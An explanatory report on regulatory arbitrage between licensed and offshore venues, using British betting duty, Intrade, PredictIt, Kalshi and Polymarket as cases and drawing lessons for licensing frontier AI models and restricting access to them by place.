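# Licensed and offshore venues: what prediction markets, online gambling and crypto suggest about licensing AI

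## What is regulatory arbitrage between licensed and offshore venues?

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that it falls under lighter rules while its substance stays the same. Services sold by telephone or over the internet are well suited to it because the seller and customer can be in different countries. When a government licenses such a service, taxes it and attaches conditions, rivals abroad often offer its residents much the same thing without a licence. Online gambling sites and crypto exchanges have long done this. So have prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of future events. Polymarket operated offshore for years while its competitor Kalshi held a US licence. Governments that want to license advanced AI models may face the same problem.

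British betting in the late 1990s is a simple example of regulatory arbitrage. A customer who bet with a bookmaker in Britain paid a 9% deduction, which covered betting duty of 6.75% and a horse racing levy. In 1999 the bookmaker Victor Chandler moved to Gibraltar and offered its former UK customers telephone betting with a 3% deduction, according to the government notice in Accountancy Age's *Court victory ends advertising for offshore betting* (2000). Customers could bet on the same races through a free call and save £60 on every £1,000 they bet.

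The bookmaker in Britain was a licensed venue, a service that the state has authorised to serve its residents and that must follow the state's rules. Chandler's Gibraltar operation was an offshore venue because it served British residents from another jurisdiction without a British licence. The channelisation rate is the share of a country's total activity on licensed venues. To interpret a figure for this rate, readers need to know whether it counts players, spending or trading volume. British officials disagreed about how far the rate would fall. In June 1999, a Home Office minister told the House of Lords that a large shift to offshore bookmakers was still a long way off (Hansard, 1999). Customs, which collected the duty, predicted that offshore operators would take between a third and a half of the UK betting market if the law stayed the same (National Audit Office, *Gambling Duties*,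 2005).

Some offshore venues try to keep a country's residents out, usually because a regulator has told them to. A geoblock refuses users who appear to be in a given place, usually based on their internet address. An identity check, which financial firms call "know your customer" (KYC), verifies who a customer is before giving access. Leakage occurs when people whom the rules exclude use the venue anyway. Chandler's customers were not leakage, since no rule forbade them to bet abroad, but they lowered the channelisation rate.

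### Arbitrage, illegality and relocation

Regulatory arbitrage has no settled definition. Murray (2025), in *White shoes in gray areas*, finds that the term became more widely used in writing on financial regulation in the 1980s, and Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, complains that some people now use it for legal avoidance of every kind. Two US law professors define it more narrowly. Frank Partnoy's 1997 article on financial derivatives covered transactions "designed specifically to reduce costs or capture profit opportunities" created by differences in law. Victor Fleischer's 2010 article, quoted in Pollman (2019), *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, described structuring a deal to exploit "a gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its regulatory treatment". Fleischer's example is a company that would be better governed if it incorporated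 in Delaware but chooses Bermuda to save tax, while its business stays the same.

Under both definitions, regulatory arbitrage can happen within a single country. *Managing Regulatory Arbitrage* (Riles, 2014) distinguishes jurisdictional arbitrage, which exploits differences between countries' laws, from categorical arbitrage, which exploits the different treatment of two things that work alike. An offshore firm that sells bank-like services to US investors without legally being a bank does both. Chandler's move was purely jurisdictional. Prediction markets also involve categorical arbitrage, because an event contract (a tradable contract that pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens) can closely resemble a bet while its seller registers it as a financial derivative.

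Fleischer called regulatory arbitrage a "perfectly legal planning technique". Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, objects that the people who do these deals differ considerably in how lawful they believe them to be, and that the phrase closes off the question. The betting case supports Partnoy. Customers could lawfully bet with Chandler in Gibraltar, but a 1981 Act banned advertisements for overseas bookmakers. The High Court ruled in July 1999 that Chandler could advertise on teletext, and the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in February 2000. British rules have since tightened. The Gambling Commission's *Illegal online gambling* (2025) applies the word "illegal" to any site that offers gambling to consumers in Great Britain without the regulator's licence. Whether an offshore venue breaks the law therefore depends on the date, and on whether the question concerns the operator,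 the customer or a third party such as an advertiser.

Regulatory arbitrage differs from ordinary relocation because, as Riles puts it, all the differences that matter are differences of law or regulatory practice. A bookmaker that moves its call centre abroad because wages are lower there has only relocated. For arbitrage to be profitable, Riles adds, the product must do the same job wherever the seller books it, and the legal difference must be stable enough and large enough to cover the cost of exploiting it. Riles also warns against treating every instance as harmful. Some differences between national rules, such as certain accounting conventions, are historical accidents that protect nobody, and working around them may do some good.

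Ordinary arbitrage tends to close price gaps, because traders buy where a thing is cheap and sell where it is expensive until the two prices meet. Partnoy argues that a price gap caused by regulation lasts for as long as the rules differ, which matters a great deal for licensing. A bookmaker in Britain could cut its own margin, but only a political decision could remove the duty it owed on every stake.

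### The user's choice

Whether a particular customer goes offshore comes down to a comparison, which one can write as an inequality:

*S* + *V* > *F* + *P* + *L*

*S* is the saving on price and *V* is the value to the customer of products the licensed venue does not offer. On the other side, *F* is friction (the time, money and effort of reaching the offshore venue), *P* is the expected penalty (the chance of punishment times its size), and *L* is the expected loss from fraud, such as a site refusing to pay out. Each term measures the offshore venue relative to the licensed one. If the licensed site requires a passport scan and the offshore site requires nothing, *F* shrinks and may turn negative.

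For Chandler's customers, *S* was £60 on every £1,000 staked, *P* was zero and *F* was close to zero. *L* was probably small too, since this was an established British bookmaker, so almost any saving would have been enough to attract them. The advertising ban increased friction by making the offer harder to hear about, but it did not change the price gap.

In an invented example, a bettor stakes £2,000 a year. The licensed site charges 5% and the offshore site 1%, so moving offshore saves £80, and the bettor values the extra markets there at £30. Workarounds and slow payments cost £40 in money and trouble, a 1% chance of a £1,000 fine costs £10, and a 5% chance of losing a £500 balance costs £25. The bettor moves offshore because the gain is £110 and the cost is £75. If a stricter licence raised the licensed site's charge to 8%, the gain would rise to £170 and the bettor would still leave.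 If a stronger barrier instead raised the cost of workarounds and slow payments to £90, the total cost would be £125 and the bettor would stay. With both changes, the bettor would leave, because the £170 gain would exceed the £125 cost.

| Invented case | Gain from going offshore | Cost of going offshore | Bettor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original licence, weak barrier | £110 | £75 | Offshore, by £35 |
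| Stricter licence, weak barrier | £170 | £75 | Offshore, by £95 |
| Original licence, strong barrier | £110 | £125 | Licensed, by £15 |
| Stricter licence, strong barrier | £170 | £125 | Offshore, by £45 |

The barrier that keeps this bettor on the licensed site under the original licence is too small under the stricter one. Every pound that a licence adds to the customer's costs must be offset by another pound of friction, penalty or risk in going offshore. The requirements that drive customers away are those they pay for but do not value. Requiring the site to keep customers' money in a protected account, by contrast, makes the offshore site look riskier and raises *L*.

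Bettors with larger stakes have more reason to move offshore, because the saving grows with every pound staked while much of the friction is a fixed cost. Suppose the original licence and the weak barrier still apply, and nine bettors stake £500 a year while one stakes £10,000. The small bettors would each gain £50 by leaving, but it would cost them £75, so they stay. The large bettor would gain £430 and leaves. The channelisation rate is then 90% by number of players and 31% by spending.

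Real users don't fit this comparison neatly. Research for the Gambling Commission found that most people who use unlicensed sites also gamble on licensed ones, so they are often choosing where to place their next bet rather than where to hold an account. Some reach unlicensed sites by accident and make no comparison. The main exception to this mixed use is people who have barred themselves from licensed sites. According to the Commission, over half a million people have signed up to GAMSTOP, the British self-exclusion scheme. Their alternative to an offshore site is not gambling online, which makes *V* very large. The Commission also reports that some customers knowingly use unlicensed sites for new markets, new games or other currencies. These categories come from qualitative interviews, and nobody yet knows how many people fall into each.

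Friction can also change for reasons that have little to do with the licence. The regulator's data point to a very large rise in people reaching illegal gambling sites through virtual private networks (VPNs, which make a user appear to be somewhere else) since the Online Safety Act came into force in July 2025, according to SBC News' *Gambling Commission data shows spike in UK black market VPN use* (2026). The Act requires age checks on pornography and some other sites. A plausible guess is that people got a VPN for those sites and then had it available for gambling. The same data showed no clear pattern in overall use of illegal sites, so the rise in VPN use does not prove that leakage rose.

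### A game in three steps

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold's *AI regulation* describes the choices of governments and firms as a game. First, a government decides whether to regulate a technology within its own borders. If it does, firms then either comply or evade the rules by moving the activity to a country with lighter ones, while still hoping to supply customers in the original country. If firms evade, the government either accepts it or responds by enforcing harder or extending its law to conduct abroad.

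The firm's decision resembles the user's. For Fleischer, the regulatory savings must exceed the added transaction costs, which depend heavily on what the firm sells. A government can seize a factory or stop cars at a port, but digital services are much harder to stop. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of online gambling websites, which a state can block, though doing so is difficult and can have side effects. Even so, they think evasion is fairly rare, partly because firms expect the third step. US and EU competition authorities, for instance, prosecute cartels that raise domestic prices even if the members struck their deal abroad. After a US appeals court held that Microsoft need not hand over emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 to reach such data. Firms may also hold back because, as Pollman argues, a place's laws come bundled with its investors, skilled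 workers and reputation, and a firm that wants the lighter rule may not want the rest.

The game can end in four ways:

- The government does not regulate, because it sees little harm or because policing evasion would cost too much.
- Firms comply and adapt their products.
- Some firms comply, others evade successfully, and the government lives with the mixture.
- Firms withdraw from the market, as Google and Meta did in China.

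Britain's betting market was heading for the mixed outcome when the government made the rule lighter, an option the third step does not mention. In October 2001 it replaced the tax on stakes with a 15% tax on bookmakers' gross profits, meaning stakes minus winnings paid out. A £1,000 bet that had cost the customer £1,090 now cost £1,000. William Hill, Coral and Ladbrokes brought their offshore businesses back, though some smaller operators stayed away. General betting duty fell from £487 million in 2000–01 to £304 million in 2002–03, then recovered to £383 million the following year. The National Audit Office credits the reform with reversing the move offshore, and the timing fits. It is harder to say whether the treasury came out ahead, because that depends on Customs' forecast of what would have happened without the reform. In the game's terms, Britain returned to the first step and chose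 a lighter rule, which is possible because the rounds can repeat.

Lancieri and colleagues point out that a firm can share its gains with a low-regulation country through jobs and exports, which gives that country a reason to keep its rules light. Governments were already competing this way in betting. Ireland was about to cut its betting tax when Chandler left for Gibraltar, according to The Independent's *Racing*.

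### Frontier models and access to them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Training one produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. With hosted access, the provider keeps the weights on its own servers and users send requests through an app or a programming interface (API). The provider can therefore check who is asking, refuse a whole country or close an account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model, train it further and share copies that the developer cannot recall. Hosted access is more like a betting site, because a regulator can put pressure on whoever runs the service. People can run published weights without a venue, although companies can also host them.

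A June 2026 order on the models of the US developer Anthropic has made two questions practical: whether licensing frontier models would drive their development or use offshore, and whether a government or provider can limit access by place or nationality. On the first, Lancieri and colleagues' point about physical assets applies to training, which depends on scarce chips, but the finished service crosses borders as easily as a bet does. On the second, a rule about nationality needs an identity check, because a geoblock only estimates where a user is and cannot distinguish a French citizen in Chicago from anyone else there.

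## How did US regulators push prediction markets offshore?

Polymarket began as a New York company and became an offshore venue after January 2022, when the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, penalised it for running an unregistered exchange. Intrade, an earlier prediction market, had been offshore from the start, and it shut out its American customers when the CFTC sued it in 2012. No licensed US exchange offered election contracts in either year. The CFTC barred two licensed exchanges from listing them, Nadex in 2012 and Kalshi in 2023. For most of this history, Americans who wanted to stake large sums on an election could do so only on an unlicensed venue.

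### Event contracts as derivatives

An event contract can work like insurance. In *KalshiEX LLC v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gives the example of a beachfront property owner who buys contracts on a hurricane reaching the area. Suppose each contract costs 10 cents and pays $1 if the hurricane comes, and the owner spends $500 on 5,000 contracts. If the hurricane hits, the $5,000 payout makes up for lost rent. If it does not, the owner loses the $500. The price is also a forecast, since traders who pay 10 cents think the chance of a hurricane is about 10%. But someone who owns no property there can buy the same contract just to make money.

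US law treats many event contracts as derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat. The Commodity Exchange Act defines one type of derivative, the swap, broadly enough to cover any payment that depends on an event with a potential financial, economic or commercial consequence. Only a registered exchange may offer such contracts to the public. The main form of registration, designation as a contract market, brings continuing duties. The CFTC listed several of them in its order against Polymarket, *In the Matter of Blockratize, Inc. d/b/a Polymarket.com*. An exchange must choose contracts that traders cannot easily manipulate, limit the size of positions, control conflicts of interest and keep records for the regulator.

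The rules for adding a new contract have loosened and then partly tightened. From 1974 to 2000 an exchange had to show the CFTC that each contract served an economic purpose. Since 2000 it has been able to certify a contract as lawful itself and open trading the next business day. In 2010 Congress allowed the CFTC to prohibit an event contract as contrary to the public interest, but only if the contract involves unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or a similar activity that the CFTC has named by regulation. Elections are not on the list, and Kalshi's case later depended on whether "gaming" covered them.

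### Iowa's exemption and Intrade's exclusion

The first real-money election market in the US avoided registration by staying small. University of Iowa faculty started what became the Iowa Electronic Markets in 1988, at first limiting US traders to those in Iowa. They wanted to admit traders nationwide for the 1992 presidential election, so they asked the CFTC whether its rules applied. In February 1992, CFTC staff replied with a no-action letter, in which an agency's staff promise not to recommend enforcement as long as the facts stay as described. The staff based their decision on the market's academic purpose and the fact that nobody earned anything from running it. The university expected fewer than 1,000 traders, each of whom could invest up to $500, though most put in $25 or less.

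A second letter in 1993 let the market expand to more elections and to contracts on economic indicators. Neither letter settled whether an election contract was a derivative. The CFTC's 2008 *Concept Release on the Appropriate Regulatory Treatment of Event Contracts* noted that staff had written the 1993 letter without asserting jurisdiction. The university kept its market open on these terms, and its traders had no reason to leave.

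Intrade had no such letter. Trade Exchange Network (TEN), an Irish company, ran the site from Dublin and served Americans, who sent their money to its foreign bank accounts. In 2005 the CFTC charged TEN with selling options to US customers outside a registered exchange. TEN settled for $150,000, according to the Associated Press (2012), when Americans made up as much as 40% of Intrade's customers. The settlement let Americans keep using the site, but TEN had to stop offering them the prohibited contracts, such as those on oil, gold and exchange rates, and show a pop-up notice when an American tried to order one.

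TEN broke those terms. A federal court found that Intrade let US customers trade 5,503 prohibited contracts between September 2007 and June 2012, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in District of Columbia Orders "Prediction Market" Companies to Pay* (2018). TEN had not blocked 2,027 of them and had lifted blocks on others. Intrade had also told the CFTC that it would operate under an exemption for venues that serve only "eligible contract participants", who are mostly institutions and wealthy people. According to the CFTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2012), Intrade certified this every year but never asked its US users how wealthy they were.

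The CFTC's staff began investigating in December 2011, gave TEN until 23 March 2012 to correct the violations, and sued on 26 November. The complaint focused on contracts about gold, oil, unemployment, economic growth and war, but Intrade barred Americans from all its real-money markets, as The Regulatory Review's *Crackdown Forces Intrade to Drop Americans* (2012) describes. People who had only bet on elections lost access too. GBH's *All Bets Are Off* (2012) quotes Intrade's instruction that American customers start closing their accounts immediately.

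Intrade stopped all trading a few months later and settled open contracts at their value on 10 March 2013, according to Finance Magnates' *Remember Intrade?*. *Are Prediction Markets Doomed to Fail?* (Burch, 2026) attributes the closure to the CFTC's lawsuit. Losing up to 40% of its customers must have hurt Intrade, but its own notice mentioned possible financial irregularities, so the lawsuit may not be the whole explanation. The filing of the lawsuit ended Intrade's US business long before any judge ruled on it. The court imposed its $3 million penalty only in July 2018, five years after the site closed, and TEN and Intrade also returned almost $250,000 to US customers.

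Where Intrade's American customers went is unclear. They had few lawful alternatives, because Iowa still capped investments at $500 and no registered exchange offered election contracts. Nadex, a registered exchange in Chicago, had proposed contracts on control of the House, control of the Senate and the presidency, according to the law firm Steptoe. The CFTC prohibited all of them in April 2012 as gaming and contrary to the public interest, less than eight months before it sued Intrade. Nadex still gained something from the lawsuit, because it sold Americans other contracts of the type that Intrade had been selling them illegally. The day after the CFTC sued, Nadex (2012) publicly commended the agency for its "aggressive action".

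### PredictIt

Two years after Intrade left, Victoria University of Wellington, in New Zealand, became the second university to get an exemption. It had proposed PredictIt, a non-profit market for US traders, and staff at the CFTC (2014) issued a no-action letter that October. PredictIt could admit 5,000 traders to each contract, and each trader could invest up to $850, a figure the university reached by adjusting Iowa's $500 limit for inflation since 1992. The university also promised identity checks and agreed not to list any economic contract that would compete with one on a regulated exchange.

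Staff had to explain why PredictIt was acceptable when Nadex's election contracts were not. They pointed to PredictIt's low limits and non-profit status, and noted that the university, unlike Nadex, did not claim the contracts would help anyone hedge a risk. The last point was odd, because hedging is one of the main reasons US law permits derivatives.

In August 2022 the CFTC's staff withdrew the letter. They wrote that the university had violated the letter's terms, but didn't say which ones, and told PredictIt to close every contract by 15 February 2023. Traders held more than $10 million of open positions on the 2024 presidential race, according to Luckbox's *The Murky Future of Political Futures Markets*, and those contracts could not pay out until long after the deadline.

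Traders, academics and PredictIt's service providers sued, though the university did not. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered in January 2023 that the market could stay open while it considered the case. In March the CFTC's staff sent a new letter that finally gave reasons, including the charge that the university had let a for-profit company operate PredictIt. Duncan (2023), in *Clarke v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, ruled for the plaintiffs that July. Judge Duncan treated the no-action letter as a form of licence, so the agency had to explain why it was withdrawing the letter. He held that reasons given after the appeal hearing came too late.

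The ruling gave PredictIt time but little legal certainty. Judge Ho, who voted with Duncan, acknowledged that no other federal appeals court had let anyone challenge the withdrawal of a no-action letter in this way. Judge Graves dissented, arguing that such a letter is only the staff's view and doesn't determine anyone's rights. PredictIt survived, and Burch reports that a later resolution raised its investment limit to $3,500 and removed the cap on traders. But the plaintiffs showed that the shutdown order had led to "a significant withdrawal of funds" before the court stepped in. It is unclear whether that money went to Polymarket, Kalshi or bank accounts.

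### A licence for Kalshi, a penalty for Polymarket

Kalshi, founded in 2018, applied for full registration instead of an exemption. It submitted application materials from December 2019 to September 2020, according to the CFTC's *Order of Designation*, while the agency's staff reviewed its rules and tested its systems. The CFTC designated it a contract market in November 2020. A condition of the designation, quoted in the CFTC's *Amended Order of Designation*, barred Kalshi from letting futures brokers handle trades or carry accounts for its customers. Kalshi therefore had to recruit traders itself instead of reaching them through firms where they already had accounts.

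Polymarket opened in June 2020, while Kalshi was still applying, and did not register. Anyone could open an account with an email address and a username, and trade with a cryptocurrency worth one dollar per coin. By January 2022, Polymarket had offered more than 900 markets and handled over $130 million in trading. Some markets were on economic questions, such as whether US growth would exceed 4.9% in a given quarter, and others were on whether Trump would win the 2020 election or the Tokyo Olympics would take place.

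The CFTC could still act against Polymarket even though its contracts ran as code on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Blockratize, the company behind Polymarket, was a Delaware corporation headquartered in New York, and the CFTC found that nearly all trading came through Polymarket's website. Even people who could trade directly on the blockchain needed the site to learn which event a contract referred to.

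The company settled on 3 January 2022 without admitting or denying the findings. The CFTC reduced the penalty to $1.4 million, about 1% of the volume the company had handled, because it cooperated. By 14 January the company had to stop offering trading that did not comply with US law, wind down the markets that broke the rules and let customers withdraw their money. It had to certify by 24 January that it had done so.

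The settlement order prohibits trading "unless such offering, solicitation or trading complies with the Act", so Polymarket could either register, as Kalshi had, or stop serving the people whom the Act protects. Press reports and a later court opinion summarise the settlement as an agreement to exclude Americans, but the order does not mention a geoblock or identity check, or state that Polymarket may serve only foreigners. Polymarket chose to exclude US users and keep trading elsewhere. Protos' *Prediction markets like Polymarket triple despite US 'ban'* reports that the company described itself as based in Panama, and that its terms of service excluded anyone who lived in, was located in or was a citizen of the United States.

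The settlement moved the business offshore without closing it. The order did not specify how well the barrier to US users had to work, and it included no ongoing test of whether Americans were still getting in. Elizabeth Davis, a former CFTC enforcement lawyer, made a similar complaint about the agency's settlements with blockchain trading services. She argued in Bloomberg's *US Traders Flock to an Election-Betting Site They're Banned From* that the settlements gave these services no facts or steps to follow to block US users effectively.

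### What the licence cost Kalshi

Kalshi's licence let it serve Americans openly, but it also gave the CFTC a chance to stop individual products. Kalshi could list contracts on hurricanes, Chinese economic growth, the Oscars and even some political questions, such as whether the federal government would shut down. The CFTC was less willing to allow contracts on elections. By August 2022 it had put a set of Kalshi's political contracts under review. On 12 June 2023 Kalshi certified a new version, on whether a given party would control the House or the Senate. Some traders would be able to invest up to $100 million in a contract, compared with $850 at PredictIt.

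Eleven days later the CFTC opened a 90-day review and asked Kalshi not to start trading. On 22 September the CFTC (2023) prohibited the contracts. It reasoned that staking money on an election is gaming, and that many states ban it. It also thought the contracts were unlikely to help businesses hedge, and feared they would encourage misinformation or give voters a financial interest in a candidate.

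The commissioners were divided. Mersinger (2023), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger Regarding Order on Certified Derivatives*, objected that the agency had gone more than 13 years without using the public rule-making process Congress had provided for such cases. Mersinger criticized the procedure but did not endorse the contracts. A general rule would at least have told exchanges in advance what they could list, whereas the case-by-case approach required Kalshi to build a product before learning whether it could sell it.

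Kalshi sued in November 2023 and won in September 2024. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that gaming means playing games, and that an election is not a game. The CFTC had also argued that a contract "involves" gaming or unlawful activity if trading it amounts to that activity. The court held that "involves" refers to the underlying event, and voting for Congress is legal. It did not decide whether election markets are good for the country, because it held that Congress had not given the CFTC power to consider that question for these contracts.

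Kalshi listed the contracts on 12 September, and people traded them for about eight hours before an appeals court halted trading to consider the CFTC's request for a stay. Kalshi's lawyers argued that a stay would cost it the return on "an enormous investment in these time-limited markets", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *District Court Vacates CFTC Prohibition on Trading "Congressional Control Contracts"* (2024). The appeals court refused the stay on 2 October, almost 16 months after Kalshi certified the contracts and five weeks before the election.

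The court called the underlying legal question "close and difficult" but refused the CFTC's request because the agency had not shown that anyone would suffer irreparable harm while the appeal continued (Millett 2024, *KalshiEX LLC v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission*). The agency's main example of manipulation was an apparently fake poll from 2017 that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow. Stabenow's price on PredictIt fell from 78 cents to 63 and finished the day at 70. Judge Millett thought this effect too slight, and noted that the CFTC could not point to any pattern of manipulation in the decades that unregistered markets had taken money on elections. The CFTC was free to return with better evidence, and its appeal was still pending just after the election, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Elections Betting Pays Off, For Now* (2024).

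The CFTC's case had some merit. A market with $100 million positions gives people more reason to spread false polls than one with an $850 limit, and PredictIt's good record does not prove that a large exchange would be safe. But the CFTC's refusal applied only to Kalshi, where it could subpoena traders and investigate manipulation, and which had barred candidates, campaign staff and employees of polling firms from trading. The refusal did nothing to reduce whatever harm the same trading could do on Polymarket.

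The refusal also increased *V*, the value of products missing from licensed venues, for Americans who wanted to bet on the election. Kalshi could not compete for these customers on price or service until October 2024. The delay was probably the licence's biggest drawback, though Burch also counts tens of millions of dollars in legal fees over the years. But the licence also allowed Kalshi to certify an election contract and then challenge the CFTC's refusal in court, which only a registered exchange can do. Kalshi won and became the first licensed exchange to offer an election contract.

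### The 2024 election on an excluded venue

Polymarket spent those 16 months building the largest market on the election. Traders wagered $3.6 billion on it in 2024, by Burch's count, nearly 28 times the volume the whole site handled before the 2022 settlement. That total overstates real demand if it includes many wash trades, in which people in effect trade with themselves. A Columbia University study that Burch cites estimated that wash trades made up about a quarter of Polymarket's past volume.

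Polymarket promoted itself heavily in the US, although it had agreed not to serve customers there. It put up posters in Manhattan showing the odds on Trump and Biden, and offered people up to $1,050 to walk around the Republican convention in Milwaukee as human billboards for three days. Its founder, Shayne Coplan, attended the convention. A Polymarket vice-president told the news site Axios that all trading took place outside the US.

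Bloomberg, however, interviewed people in the US who had recently placed bets on Polymarket and who asked for anonymity to protect their income from the site. Polymarket's terms prohibited using a VPN to get round the block, but social media was full of instructions for doing so. The company also told traders that they could fund their accounts from PayPal and Robinhood, whose crypto transfers were available only to US users, though customers elsewhere could pay through other services. This evidence shows that Americans were using the site, but not how many. The CFTC had not accused Polymarket of breaking the settlement by that summer, although it had already stated in another case that blocking US internet addresses was not enough to keep Americans out.

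The CFTC was meanwhile trying to shrink the licensed market. In May 2024 it proposed a general ban on derivatives tied to elections and sports, and its chairman, Rostin Behnam, argued that election contracts degraded the democratic process. The ban would have applied directly to Kalshi, but it would have affected Polymarket only as far as the CFTC could keep US users out.

Enforcement intensified on 13 November 2024, eight days after the election, when FBI agents searched Coplan's home in New York and seized his phone. According to Burch, the FBI was investigating whether Polymarket had facilitated betting on elections, which more than half of US states prohibit. Federal investigators dropped the investigation in July 2025, and Polymarket returned to the US later that year by buying an exchange that already had a CFTC licence.

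## What happened to Polymarket's US users and to its licensed rival?

Americans kept trading on Polymarket's international exchange after Kalshi gave them a legal alternative. They accounted for about 30% of its trading between May 2025 and April 2026, according to the best available estimate. Kalshi still grew faster, and by July 2026 it handled about two-thirds of the two companies' combined volume, according to ABC News' *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (2026). Polymarket has since opened a licensed US exchange and kept the offshore one.

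### Two estimates of US trading

Polymarket's international exchange records trades on a public blockchain, but each trader appears only as a wallet, an account with no name or country attached. Americans who use the exchange usually also hide their location with a VPN. Harry Crane, a statistician at Rutgers University, therefore estimated US use indirectly in a June 2026 study for Crane & Zeng Consulting. WIRED's *Americans Are Trading Billions of Dollars on Polymarket’s Banned Offshore Platform* (2026) describes his method. Crane assumed that Americans trade at different hours from other people and prefer different markets, such as those on US sports and elections. He then estimated the American share of trading volume from the trading hours and the mix of markets.

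The study estimated that US users accounted for about 30% of Polymarket's $55.6 billion of trading over the year, with a range of $10.6 billion to $26.7 billion (19% to 48%). It also covered four smaller offshore venues. BeInCrypto's *US Traders Fuel 25% of Tracked Offshore Prediction Market Volume* reports that including them gives a central estimate of $21.2 billion and raises the top of the range to $34 billion. The bottom stays at $10.6 billion, which in effect assumes that no Americans use the smaller venues.

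This method can mistake someone in Toronto who follows American football for an American, or an American who trades on European football in the middle of the night for a foreigner. Trading hours are also little help in locating automated traders, which can run at any time. Crane also estimated that Americans did about half of the trading in Polymarket's sports markets, but this figure needs extra caution because the method treats an interest in US sports as evidence that a trader is American. Charles Martineau, a finance professor at the University of Toronto who has studied Polymarket, considered the overall estimate imperfect but reasonable.

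The Coalition for Prediction Markets, a trade group, paid for the study, though Crane kept editorial control. *Prediction markets form coalition amid scrutiny from state regulators* (Kinery, 2025) lists Kalshi, Crypto.com, Coinbase, Robinhood and Underdog among the group's founders. Polymarket is not a member. A high estimate of offshore trading helps the members argue for action against their competitor and for lighter rules for themselves. The study's assumptions therefore deserve close scrutiny, although the wide published range suggests that Crane did not hide the uncertainty.

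The data firm Allium tried to link Polymarket wallets to countries, but could do so for only about 6% of them. Denk and Shehdula, in *US-linked wallets are the biggest political crowd on Polymarket despite being geoblocked*, found that Americans were by far the largest national group in the site's political markets, and that they picked winners no better than anyone else. This ranking overstates the US presence if American wallets are easier to place than others, perhaps because more of them have dealt with companies that know their owners, and understates it if Americans take more trouble to hide. Allium's work supports the view that many Americans use the site, but it can't confirm Crane's 30%.

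### The channelisation rate

Licensed US venues handled $74 billion in the year that Crane studied. Together with the estimates of US trading offshore, this gives a channelisation rate by trading volume:

- At the low estimate, offshore venues had 10.6 / (74 + 10.6) = 12.5% of US activity, so the channelisation rate was 87.5%.
- At the high estimate, they had 34 / (74 + 34) = 31.5%, so the rate was 68.5%.
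- At the central estimate, they had 21.2 / (74 + 21.2) = 22%, so the rate was 78%.

The calculation treats all trading on licensed venues as American. If foreigners did a tenth of it, the offshore share of US activity would be 13.7% to 33.8%, which is not a large change.

A difference in how venues count volume could matter more. If a trader pays 20 cents for a contract that could pay $1, one data provider may count 20 cents of trading and another may count $1, the contract's face value. If the licensed total uses face value and the offshore total does not, leakage is larger than it appears. Wash trading makes leakage appear larger than it is, because fake trades inflate offshore volume. None of these figures measures how many people are involved, and a few thousand heavy traders could account for most of the offshore dollars.

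### Did the licensed market draw users back?

Licensed volume rose 866% from 2024 to 2025, while offshore volume rose 179%. Chepkova (2026), in *The CFTC's New Rulebook Doesn't Reach a $34 Billion Offshore Prediction Market*, takes this as a sign that licensed access pulls users away from offshore sites. The totals behind the percentages make that less clear (Traders Union, *U.S. offshore prediction market activity reaches up to $34 billion, report says*; the two reports on Crane's study above).

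| Period | Offshore venues | Licensed US venues | Licensed share of world volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $14.2 billion | $2.6 billion | 16% |
| 2025 | $39.6 billion | $25.4 billion | 39% |
| May 2025 to April 2026 | about $85 billion | $74 billion | about 47% |

Chepkova puts the last offshore figure at $93.9 billion, but the study's percentages fit $85 billion. The shares in the table include foreigners who are free to use offshore venues, so they are not channelisation rates.

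Licensed venues started from a very small base, and offshore venues added more trading in dollars in 2025, about $25 billion against $23 billion. By April 2026, Kalshi's monthly volume had grown to $14.81 billion, 22 times its level of May 2025. Polymarket's had grown sevenfold to $9.01 billion, so its international exchange was not losing volume overall as Kalshi grew.

Much of Kalshi's growth came from a different kind of customer. Bankless' *Crypto betting kicks off* reports that Kalshi's weekly volume first passed Polymarket's when the American football season began in September 2025, and that sports made up 95% of Kalshi's trading then. Kalshi's original licence had barred it from using brokers, but by then it was also reaching customers through the brokerage apps Robinhood and Webull. The Pew Research Center found that politics made up 4% of Kalshi's total volume and 32% of Polymarket's.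 Many of Kalshi's new users were probably sports bettors who had never held a crypto wallet and so were not returning from an offshore venue.

If users had returned, US trading on Polymarket should have fallen, or at least grown more slowly than foreign trading, once Americans could use Kalshi. Crane's study gives one estimate for a whole year, so it cannot show a trend. Polymarket's international volume fell from about $9 billion in April 2026 to $7.1 billion in May, the month its own licensed app opened to everyone. But Particle.news' *Offshore Polymarket Still Handles Billions While U.S. Platform Lags* reports that the app handled only $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion a month, so its gain was too small to explain a drop of nearly $2 billion.

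Kalshi probably captured a lot of new demand, some of which would otherwise have gone offshore, and won back fewer of the people already using offshore venues. Those people had reasons to stay. Many offshore venues do not check identity, so *F*, the extra friction of using them rather than a licensed exchange, may be negative for a customer who already owns cryptocurrency. Polymarket's international exchange also offers contracts that no US exchange lists.

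### Kalshi's lobbying and the new federal rules

Kalshi used Polymarket both to promote itself as the legal option and to argue against tighter rules. Its spokeswoman, Sara Slane, called Polymarket "illegal" in 2025 and contrasted it with Kalshi's daily contact with the CFTC, according to Front Office Sports' *Polymarket Moves Closer to Reentering the U.S*. Kalshi's co-founder Luana Lopes Lara wrote to the CFTC on 30 April 2026 that restricting licensed exchanges without dealing with offshore ones would push more trading out of the agency's reach.

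The user's inequality supports this argument when a rule removes a product from licensed venues, but not when customers value the rule, as with surveillance that catches insiders. No one has measured how many traders a given restriction would drive away. Kalshi would also benefit from the argument whether or not it were true.

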